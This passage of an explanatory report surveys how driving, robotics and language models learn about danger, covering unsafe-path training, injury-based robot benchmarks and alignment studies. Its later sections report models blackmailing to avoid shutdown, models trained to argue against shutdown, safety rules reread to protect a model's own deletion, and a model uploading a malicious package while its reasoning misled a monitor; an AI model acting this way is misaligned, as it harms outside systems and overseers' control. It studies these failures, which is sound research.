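The model learns from these failures in two ways while it continues to imitate the expert. One part of the training pushes its planned path away from the unsafe ones:

penalty = 0.9 × *a* − *d*, or zero if this is negative

Here *a* is the average distance between the unsafe path and the expert's path, and *d* is the distance between the unsafe path and the model's path. If an unsafe path is 0.8 metres from the expert's, the penalty starts when the model's path comes within 0.72 metres of the unsafe one, so the expert's own path incurs no penalty. The other part trains the model to rate the expert's path above the unsafe ones for the scene in view, because the same path may be safe on one road and dangerous on another.

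The researchers tested the method on difficult scenes, using a score from 0 to 100 that combines safety, progress and comfort.

| Training | Score on difficult scenes |
|---|---|
| Original model | 37.7 |
| More imitation of the expert | 38.2 |
| Pushing away from unsafe paths | 39.1 |
| Rating paths against the scene | 38.8 |
| Both methods together | 40.4 |

Further imitation barely raised the score, and the unsafe examples added another 2.2 points. The researchers tested their settings on the same difficult scenes, so the score of 40.4 may be slightly too high, but the other settings they tested still scored between 39.0 and 39.8. On ordinary scenes, the score rose from 92.2 to 93.3.

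On the individual measures, the model mainly improved at staying on the road. In the original difficult scenes, its score for this rose from 88.7 to 94.4, while its score for avoiding at-fault collisions slipped from 96.8 to 96.6. In simulated follow-up scenes, the road score rose from 75.8 to 78.0 and the collision score slipped from 79.5 to 79.2. In one example, somebody opens the door of a parked car and the new model leaves more room than the old one, but the average collision scores did not improve.

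The advantage was also uneven when the model had to drive continuously in a simulator, where each decision affects what happens next. The overall score rose from 27.2 to 30.6, entirely because of the easy scenes, where it went from 64.0 to 81.7. The score fell slightly in medium scenes, from 16.1 to 14.2 in hard scenes, and from 12.6 to 10.8 in extreme scenes. Learning to reject certain unsafe paths in recorded scenes did not help the model cope with aggressive drivers.

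Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, stopped using the expert's choices altogether. Their system, ZTRS, learns by scoring 16,384 possible paths in every scene against written driving rules. On the same kind of difficult scenes, it scored 2.8 to 3.8 points higher, depending on the image-processing network, than a strong system that had learned partly from human driving. The researchers obtained the 16,384 paths by grouping recorded human driving, so the range of possible movements still came from people.

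Both methods depend on what the scoring program treats as a failure. NegWAM's program replays the traffic as recorded. If a pedestrian waited at the kerb and never stepped out, the program could still count a path as safe when it passed her too fast and too close. A driver giving a commentary would have mentioned that she might step out.

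## Robots: injury reports as a source of knowledge about danger

Engineers often train household and factory robots on recordings of people doing a task or steering a robot through it. These recordings contain almost no injuries, partly because injuries are rare in ordinary life. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 62 million injuries in the United States in 2023. With about 335 million people awake for 16 hours a day, that is roughly one injury per 32,000 waking hours, so a thousand hours of footage of everyday life would have about a 3% chance of including one. People demonstrating a task are probably also more careful than usual, and engineers have little reason to keep a recording in which somebody got hurt.

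A robot that copies such recordings can do its task well and still be dangerous. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) covers 24 vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. On one set of standard tasks, 15 of them succeeded more than 90% of the time, yet 18% to 28% of their runs broke a safety limit. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) adds that this kind of training does not teach a model to decline a command it can carry out.

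### Dangers that depend on what objects are

Robot safety has traditionally meant limiting a robot's speed and force, keeping it at a distance from people and planning paths without collisions. But *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot can follow a collision-free path and still put a phone in water. Measuring distances does not reveal this danger, because it depends on what the objects are.

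In one of their test tasks, the robot must put a cup on a coaster, with a laptop in between. Suppose a person demonstrates the task with a full cup and carries it round the laptop. The recording would show the curved path, but not that the person was worried about a spill or that an empty cup could safely have gone straight across.

Inverse constraint learning could learn a rule from the detour, but a program that uses only positions would infer that the patch of table under the laptop is off limits. If somebody then moved the laptop, the robot would keep avoiding the empty patch and might carry the next drink over the keyboard. To learn the right rule, the program would need to know which objects hold liquid and which are electrical. A person could state this rule directly: "Don't carry drinks over electronics."

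That advice almost certainly appears in the training text of general-purpose AI models, but the models don't reliably act on it. Zhu and colleagues let six current models control a robot arm in 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. Between 9% and 77% of runs ended in harm, depending on the model and the setting, counting potential harm such as carrying a knife over somebody's hand. GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip, and Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water.

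Some of the dangers depend on what happened earlier. In one task, the user asks the robot to take a pan off the heat and put it on a wooden board, then to hand the pan to the user. An image from the second step shows a pan on a board, but not that the pan was just on the heat. On the physical robot, some models instead became too cautious to do harmless work when people were nearby.

### Turning hospital records into questions

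Demonstrations rarely include accidents, so researchers at Google DeepMind looked for them in hospital records. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses a US system that collects reports from the emergency departments of about 100 hospitals. The system records about 500,000 injuries a year, each with a diagnosis, the patient's age and sex, and a very short account. One account reads "56 YOF CLEANING KITCHEN TONGS AND CUT FINGER", where YOF means "year-old female".

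The researchers took 338,265 cases from 2023 and used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to write an imagined scene leading up to each injury, from the point of view of the injured person or somebody nearby, such as a parent. The model then generated actions that would make the injury more or less likely. In one scene, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the proposed action is to forget the guard. In another, a school custodian has mopped a hallway just before students change classes, and can either put up warning signs or leave.

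These questions became part of the ASIMOV benchmark. To make some of them harder, the researchers had a language model add a fact that should reverse the answer.

For a second part of the benchmark, the researchers took ordinary frames from video of robots and people doing everyday tasks in homes and offices. They used a model to propose a dangerous addition to each frame, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator to draw it in. They then used the model to write several contexts and instructions for the new picture. Picking up the chainsaw might be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler clearing the table. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) describes a dataset, also built on real robot footage, for training models to refuse malicious instructions and avoid injuring people.

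### Rules generated from pictures

Sermanet and colleagues also generated rules for robots, which they call constitutions, by adapting an existing method for guiding language models with written principles. For each edited picture, the model wrote rules that would prevent the bad outcome. The chainsaw picture led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". A program then went through the list and kept only rules that added something new and did not conflict with those already chosen.

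The researchers improved many rules by having a model repeatedly look for exceptions and amend the rules to account for them. For example, a robot surgeon that strictly obeyed Asimov's law against injuring a human being would refuse to perform a life-saving operation, because it would have to cut the patient, so the model amended the law to minimise harm.

The researchers scored a set of rules by giving it to Gemini 1.5 Pro and asking whether each test instruction broke the rules. The agreement rate is the share of its answers that matched people's votes on whether the instruction was desirable. It does not measure injuries, because nobody carried out the instructions, and people can find an instruction undesirable for reasons other than safety.

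The best set of rules reached 84.3%, but this is an average of two tests. In the second test, the researchers told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad while still obeying any rules it had.

| Rules given to the model | Normal test | Good and bad swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Nine principles from the AI company Anthropic | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
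| Best generated set | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Most of the generated rules' advantage over having no rules comes from the second test, where a model without rules had nothing to restrain it. In the normal test, the best generated set added only 4.1 percentage points. A two-line set about what a good person would do, written by people and amended once by a model, scored higher on that test, at 88.8%. The results are therefore better evidence that the generated rules protect against a corrupted model than that they improve judgement in an ordinary kitchen.

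The best set also has about 300,000 characters, the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues value written rules because people can read and correct them, but few owners would check a set that long. A set of 32 rules with about 12,500 characters scored nearly as well, at 82.3%.

Some generated rules plainly need correcting. One rule prohibited the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision. In a live demonstration, the model flagged cutting a banana as a violation of a rule protecting fragile items.

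The hospital records helped test the robot rules, which came entirely from the edited pictures. Six of the rules raised agreement on the injury questions from 89.7% to 94.7%, which suggests that rules drawn from one source of information about danger can help with questions drawn from another. But those questions covered only 50 situations.

### The last chance to prevent an injury

Jindal and colleagues followed this with ASIMOV-2.0, which has three parts. The first contains 319 written situations based on hospital records. The second contains 287 short videos based on the same records and made by a video generator. The third contains 164 pictures, each with a limit on what a particular robot can do, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and the model must point to the objects the robot may handle.

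Five people answered the questions about each situation and video, and the researchers dropped cases where the five disagreed too much. The table gives results for leading models in September 2025.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Which injury is most likely? (text) | 92.3% correct, average of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Would the injury be severe? (text) | 88.7% correct, average of the same three |
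| How would a proposed action change the risk? (text) | 74% correct for the top models |
| How severe would the injury be after that action? (text) | 66% correct for the top models |
| When was the last chance to prevent the injury? (video) | Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average |
| Which objects may this robot handle? (pictures) | Models chose a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

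The models were much better at naming a danger than at judging what to do about it. They also recognised risks less well on video. Accuracy fell by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5, with a smaller drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Of all the questions in these tests, the one about the last chance to step in comes closest to testing an expert's sense of timing. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* gives an example in which a child is near an electrical outlet and a model puts the last moment to step in at 3.5 seconds into the video. After that moment, nobody can be sure of preventing the shock, so the scene is in what Qadri and colleagues call the backward reachable tube.

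That moment depends on the helper's speed and distance. The raters had to judge when a humanoid robot could still have prevented the injury, but a slow robot across the room would have to start earlier than a fast one beside the child. An average error of 0.75 seconds is also large for many accidents. For example, a glass that slips off a worktop one metre high reaches the floor in about 0.45 seconds. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the raters' answer in 56% of the videos.

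Among questions about the limits of a robot's body, the models made the most mistakes on those about grippers. In one task, they had to choose where a simple clamp should grasp the object in a picture, given that an off-balance object would rotate out of its grip. All three leading models chose an unsafe place. People rarely have to think about this, and neither a hospital record nor a film of human hands would contain the answer.

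The researchers then trained a robotics model on 200 more pictures. Each came with a short reasoning trace that listed the objects, marked each one as allowed or forbidden, and then pointed to the allowed ones. A further round of training penalised the model for pointing to anything forbidden. The trained model had fewer violations than any of the other models, and its reasoning was half as long as before. The score does not count permitted objects that a model leaves out, so a model that pointed at nothing would get a perfect score. The trained model is unlikely to have improved just by pointing at fewer objects, because its accuracy on a separate pointing test hardly changed. The researchers did not report how much of the improvement came from the reasoning traces and how much from the penalty.

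### From naming a danger to stopping the robot

Google DeepMind's later models did better on these tests. In *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, Graesser and Xu (2026) reported in April that the company's robotics models perceived injury risks 6% more accurately on text and 10% more accurately on video than Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general model.

In July, the company released Gemini Robotics 2, a group of models that includes a planner (Gemini Robotics ER 2) and a model that carries out the movements. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the planner beat its predecessor and other leading models at following physical limits and detecting people. It also stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear.

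Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduced a new benchmark with this release, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests what a planner does when it is in charge of a robot. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities:

- refusing tasks that break the robot's operating limits
- stopping the robot when hardware fails or a person comes too close
- withholding tasks that the movement model probably cannot do
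- asking a person for help when an instruction or scene is unclear

The company published the details in a separate safety report. The choice of abilities makes sense given the results of ASIMOV-2.0, where models could usually name the likely injury but often misjudged an action. The last two abilities also resemble genuine experts' ability to recognise an unfamiliar situation, as Kahneman and Klein describe it.

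A robot can avoid some of these dangers without a model that understands scenes. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) argues that a simple monitoring program can easily enforce a clear limit, such as halting when a person is within half a metre. A language model is more useful for dangers that can't be defined by a number, but there is little reason to trust it with those if it cannot follow the half-metre rule.

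Google DeepMind describes stopping for people as ongoing research, not a guaranteed safety feature. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the planner's model card, tells users not to use the robotics models for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transport.

### What a hospital record leaves out

Injury reports describe harm that happened, which gives them a clear advantage over demonstrations and interviews. Emergency departments treat people hurt in skids that a careful driver may never have experienced. Across hundreds of thousands of cases, the reports include accidents that no single expert would see or think to mention.

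However, an injury report describes events only from the injury onward. The one about the kitchen tongs does not record whether the woman was hurrying or had noticed a sharp edge. Gemini had to invent such details when it wrote the test situations, and a video generator invented everything the videos show before the injury, including the warning signs a helper could act on. A robot trained on these videos might learn how the generator depicts accidents instead of how they happen.

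The people who supplied the correct answers were not at the scene either. Like the observers in Nisbett and Wilson's account, they judged what was plausible. This works well for hot stoves and loose pills, where common knowledge is right. It would work badly for a backdraft, because most people would take clearing smoke as a good sign. Dropping the cases that raters disagreed on makes the benchmark more reliable, but it may also remove the cases where an expert would know better than the raters.

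Injury reports also leave out near misses, because a woman who wobbles on a chair and catches hold of the shelf does not go to hospital. They leave out damage that injures no one, such as a robot putting a phone in water. Robots may also make mistakes that people never would. A person drops a hot pan because it hurts, but a robot with a metal gripper can keep holding it and hand it to somebody.

Injury reports also omit how often the same act was harmless. In an invented example, a hospital treats 900 people in one year who fell from ladders and 100 who fell from chairs. If people nearby climbed ladders 9 million times that year and stood on chairs 100,000 times, ladders led to one injury in 10,000 uses and chairs to one in 1,000. Standing on a chair was therefore ten times as dangerous, but a robot that judged risk from the reports alone would bring the chair, because ladders caused nine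 times as many injuries.

Ordinary recordings could supply the missing counts, since they show people climbing on chairs and ladders without falling. But they would not show what a good carer notices before an elderly person reaches for the top shelf. An interviewer could ask carers about that, and the injury reports would at least show which falls to cover.

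## Language models: training on safe behaviour and training on reasons

Wagner and colleagues did not compare driving models trained with and without reasons, but researchers at the AI company Anthropic have made a similar comparison with language models. Their tests involve blackmail and sabotage rather than fires or falls, but the demonstrations have the same gap, because a record of good behaviour does not show why the alternative was wrong.

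In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in staged dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would prevent this. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

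### Correct behaviour with and without reasons

The researchers first tried showing the model what to do. They used Claude to generate dilemmas and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did nothing wrong. They then fine-tuned the model by continuing its training on these transcripts. Misconduct fell only to 15%, even though the dilemmas were much like those in the tests.

In some transcripts, the assistant carried on with its task and never mentioned the chance to misbehave. As with the limescale remover left in the cupboard, nothing in these transcripts showed the option that wasn't taken.

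For the next version, the researchers had the assistant write its answers with extra instructions, such as to oppose deception, admit uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant again behaved correctly, but it explained its ethical reasons more often. In one transcript, it wrote that changing performance data would be falsification and planned to object through proper channels instead. Training on the best set of these transcripts reduced misconduct to about 3%.

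The amount of data does not explain the difference, because the researchers got similar results when they cut every set to 8,000 transcripts. But the instructions may also have changed what the assistant did, for example by making it report a problem it would otherwise have ignored. The reasons probably account for much of the improvement, though this comparison cannot show how much.

These reasons were part of the answer that a user would see. The researchers had switched off the separate reasoning trace.

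### Advice about somebody else's dilemma

Kutasov and colleagues worried that training on dilemmas so close to the tests would improve the test results but little else, so they wrote a different set of transcripts in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act on a larger share of the network without human approval.

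Claude generated these transcripts from its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. It wrote a scenario and the user's question, improved the question, and drafted an answer. It then rewrote the answer after comparing it with the relevant part of the constitution. The table gives the results and the amount of training data in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

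| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Near-test dilemmas, correct behaviour | about 30 million | 15% |
| Near-test dilemmas, correct behaviour with reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same with more transcripts | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | no figure | 19% |

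Training on three million tokens of advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of dilemmas that closely resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader set of conduct tests. Anthropic had trained an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the test-like dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model on which Anthropic used the newer methods.

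Most of the benefit depended on the final rewrite. Leaving out the earlier step that improved the user's question raised misconduct only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error. But the rewrite could change the advice as well as the reasons for it, so this result shows the value of careful answers in general.

Training data can also remain harmful after the bad actions are removed. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes training Llama 3.3 on synthetic records of harmful tool use. The trained model leaked information in a staged test about 24% of the time, up from 4.6% before training. Filtering the harmful actions out of the records made no meaningful difference.

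### Taking the reasons out again

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the idea on small models with simpler behaviour. They first taught a model to put a box around its final answer, using only mathematics questions, and then asked it about other subjects, such as gifts. It boxed 10.3% of its answers. When they added a sentence to each training answer saying that the assistant always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%.

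However, a sentence that had nothing to do with boxes raised it to 62.5%, which the researchers could not explain. Other irrelevant sentences worked less well, some much less, so the content of the sentence mattered, but a good part of the improvement did not depend on it. The sentence about boxes was also closer to a rule than a reason, since it did not say why anyone would want a box.

In a second experiment, which used fuller reasons, the researchers trained models on advice about topics such as food, clothing and pest control, in which the assistant took animal suffering into account. For one version, they kept the recommendations but replaced the concern for animals with ordinary practical reasons. Models trained on this version expressed less concern for animals when answering new questions. This experiment tests the effect of reasons more directly than Anthropic's, because the recommendations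 stayed the same. But the scores measured concern expressed in the answers, so a model could score well by repeating the kind of reason it had seen.

Training on reasons can strengthen bad behaviour in the same way. In a third experiment, models learned to argue against being shut down, and those trained on the most explicit reasons for staying in operation argued most strongly in new situations.

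De la Fuente and Conmy also found that training a model on reasons written by a different model strengthened the trained behaviour more than training it on its own reasons, but reduced its accuracy more on a test of difficult science questions. Experts' explanations could have the same drawback, since the model did not write them either. In a related experiment, mixing in the model's own answers to ordinary questions from the start prevented most of the loss of accuracy. Adding those answers only at the end restored the accuracy but weakened the behaviour.

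### Reading the explanation first

A demonstration can fit several reasons. If a recording shows a driver braking outside a school, with both a sign and children in view, either could be the reason. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tried to settle this ambiguity before a language model saw any demonstrations. A model spec, like Claude's constitution, sets out how a developer wants a model to behave. During midtraining, which comes after general training on text and before fine-tuning, their model read generated documents, such as memos, blog posts and research reports, that discussed the spec and the reasons behind it.

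The researchers demonstrated the method with two copies of a small Llama model. They trained one on documents that explained certain cheese preferences by valuing affordability, and the other on documents that explained the same preferences by American values. They then trained both on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first model tended to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

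Since the cheese conversations were identical, the difference must have come from the documents. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* adds that the documents had to present the behaviour as a result of the value, and that mentioning both was not enough.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment as closely as they could on six models. They wanted to know whether the documents changed what a model learned from the cheese conversations, or simply made it more pro-American or keener on affordable things whatever came next. They calculated

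interaction = effect of the documents with cheese training − effect of the documents without it

Baines and colleagues found that the documents raised Llama's share of pro-American answers by 16 percentage points more in a model with cheese training than in one without it. This difference is called the interaction. Llama showed no clear interaction for affordability. Of the 12 combinations of model and value, six had a clearly positive interaction, one was borderline and five had none. The effect therefore appears to be real in some models but small and unreliable. Each result came from a single training run.

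Training on documents can also link behaviours that have no sensible connection. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained models on documents about a fictional character called Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. They then fine-tuned the models only to explain science like a rubber duck, and the models began telling users to let their friendships drift away. Across three such characters and two models, the second behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of responses. It never appeared in models that had not been trained on the documents.

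Explaining science like a duck is no reason to discourage friendships, so the models evidently learned an association between the two. The cheese models may also have learned an association rather than working out what their reasons implied. The same process could cause trouble with expert accounts if, for example, documents describe a skilled commander's good judgement alongside a bad personal habit. Training a model on the judgement might then bring out the habit too.

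### Staged dilemmas after reading the explanation

Li and colleagues next applied their method to staged dilemmas in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. The spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends do not justify harmful means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. All the fine-tuning examples were simple conversations with no tools, so the models had to apply what they had learned to a very different situation.

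| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning traces | 48% | 14% |
| Explanatory documents, then the same demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The comparison method in the middle row also supplied reasons, because its demonstrations included reasoning traces. The results therefore show the benefit of training on an explanation first, rather than the benefit of having any reasons at all. Models trained on the documents and then on demonstrations without traces also did better than the comparison method. Training on the documents alone did much worse than training on both documents and demonstrations.

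The advantage can disappear with enough fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and increased the demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. The models trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same level. With the most data, however, Qwen3-32B showed almost no misconduct under either method when the demonstrations included reasoning traces, so the test was too easy to reveal any remaining difference. The results with little data matter more for dangerous work, where good demonstrations are scarce.

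Baines and colleagues closely reproduced the main result. They measured misconduct of 3% and 11% in the models Li and colleagues had released, and 6% in a Qwen2.5 model they trained themselves. When they replaced 2% of the demonstrations with responses that violated the spec, misconduct in the Qwen2.5 model rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% in a model that had not been trained on the documents. When they replaced 20%, misconduct returned to the level of the starting model.

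Recordings of real experts are likely to include some bad examples, such as the surgeon who forgot about an artery and tied it off while chatting. An explanation may limit the damage from these examples, but somebody still has to find and remove them.

In another experiment, Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained a model on documents about a charter for choosing crews, then on 8,192 cases in which the charter's choice was also the most profitable. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with 164 cases changed to favour profit over the charter, and the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, the second model described and endorsed the charter about as often as the first, so interviews alone would not have revealed the change in behaviour.

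### Bare rules, rules with reasons and more rules

To find out which kind of explanation worked best, Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first contained only the rules. The second added the values and motives behind each rule. The third divided each rule into many sub-rules and was as long as the second, so neither had an advantage over the other from its length. They used the same amount of training data for each spec.

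Both longer specs reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules. The researchers also looked for reasoning that twisted a model's own safety rules to justify harm. According to The Decoder, a model might describe its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action a rule was supposed to prevent. The table shows how often models reasoned this way.

| Spec | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
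| Rules with more sub-rules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

A rule against irreversible actions leaves open whose loss it is meant to prevent, so a model can read it as forbidding the model's own deletion. Stating the purpose makes that reading harder to defend, while adding sub-rules excludes only the misreadings that somebody has foreseen. Similarly, the officer who sent a crew through the front door of a burning house could name exceptions to his rule because he knew its purpose.

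The evidence comes from five rules and one kind of misconduct. The Decoder also notes that Li and colleagues did not test the method against stronger training pressure such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results.

Models follow a rule much less reliably when they have only read about it than when they have seen it demonstrated. In one experiment, Baines and colleagues demonstrated only five of their charter's seven clauses during fine-tuning. The models learned those five fully. Reading about the other two raised compliance with them from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, a large model, and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B, a smaller one. Some of that improvement came from worked examples in the documents, since it shrank when the researchers replaced the examples for those two clauses with general descriptions.

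They also found that fine-tuning models on four rules of an invented programming language made the models less likely to follow four other rules that had only been described to them. Polanyi's medical students had similar difficulty with textbook lists of symptoms.

### Results from other companies

An interpretability team at Google DeepMind adapted both Anthropic methods to Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning on conversations improved the model's results on all four of the team's alignment tests, and midtraining on documents improved its results on most of them. The team did not train a version without reasons, so the results support the methods as a whole but provide little evidence about what the reasons contributed.

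The team spent weeks on the documents without a good result, and early versions badly damaged the model's other abilities. Midtrained models could list the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. In one early set of fine-tuning examples, the assistant asked for clarification whenever a request was vague. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?"

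Critical decision method interviews with experts concentrate on non-routine incidents, so a model trained only on them might treat every fire as exceptional. The Google DeepMind team found that mixing in ordinary training data reduced similar problems.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a mostly negative result. The researchers trained three versions of a model similar to o4-mini. One was first trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behaved well, another on the same number about systems that behaved badly, and the third on neither set. The documents also explained why each system had rejected the alternative. All three versions were then trained to reason about mathematics and code. The documents affected answers to multiple-choice questions that resembled them, but the three versions did not differ significantly on average in more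 realistic tests, where the model worked as an agent.

OpenAI gave the model no safety demonstrations after the documents. That may explain much of the difference from Li and colleagues' result, although the documents and models also differed. Kutasov and colleagues had more success with a similar approach, training a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories that narrated an AI character's reasons for acting well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training was itself designed to reduce harmful behaviour.

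### Principles are easier to write down than cues

The reasons used in these studies came from written principles, not from interviews with people who do a job, and language models turned them into conversations and documents. The tests also concern ethical conduct, which makes them easier in one respect than tests about physical danger would be. A model's training data includes a great deal about blackmail and why it is wrong, so a short explanation can draw on that knowledge. The data probably includes much less about how a spongy roof feels to a firefighter, and no general principle will supply that information.

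The conversation about the power grid shows that principles are not always enough. Claude declined to recommend a limit for the automated defences because it did not know how the grid was built. It suggested finding out why an automated response had cut power to 47,000 customers in 2019, and asking what would have happened in a recent attack under different limits. These are sensible questions, close to those in a critical decision method interview, but the grid's engineers would have to answer them.

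Expert reasons would also be harder to check. Kutasov and colleagues' most important step was to compare each answer with a constitution, but no such document exists for the knowledge that interviews are meant to uncover. The nearest substitute may be a merged account like the one surgeons corrected in Campbell and colleagues' study, which could still contain errors that the experts share. The shutdown experiment suggests that training on a bad reason can affect a model's behaviour in new situations.

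### When a model explains the evidence away

A good reason also helps little if the model misjudges its situation. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

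The model's own record contained evidence that these systems were real. Researchers later showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Asking the copies directly may explain some of this gap. But the model was not simply overlooking the question, because it described what it saw as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions.

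The captain in the burning house took an unexpected quiet as a reason to leave, but Claude Mythos 5 took signs of a real internet as proof of a very elaborate simulation. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with stronger evidence, the model more often wrote that the internet might be real, but its actions did not change significantly. It abandoned the original upload only when it was given an explicit message that the system was live on the public internet.

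In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real targets apparently because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models had written. The written reasoning also misled an automated monitor, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

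Anthropic found no single cause. In a follow-up experiment, it trained another version of the model on a wider range of exercises in good conduct. This version was less inclined to explain away inconvenient evidence, averaging about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10 (lower is better), compared with 4.1 for Claude Mythos 5. In one kind of exercise Anthropic uses, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it stops.
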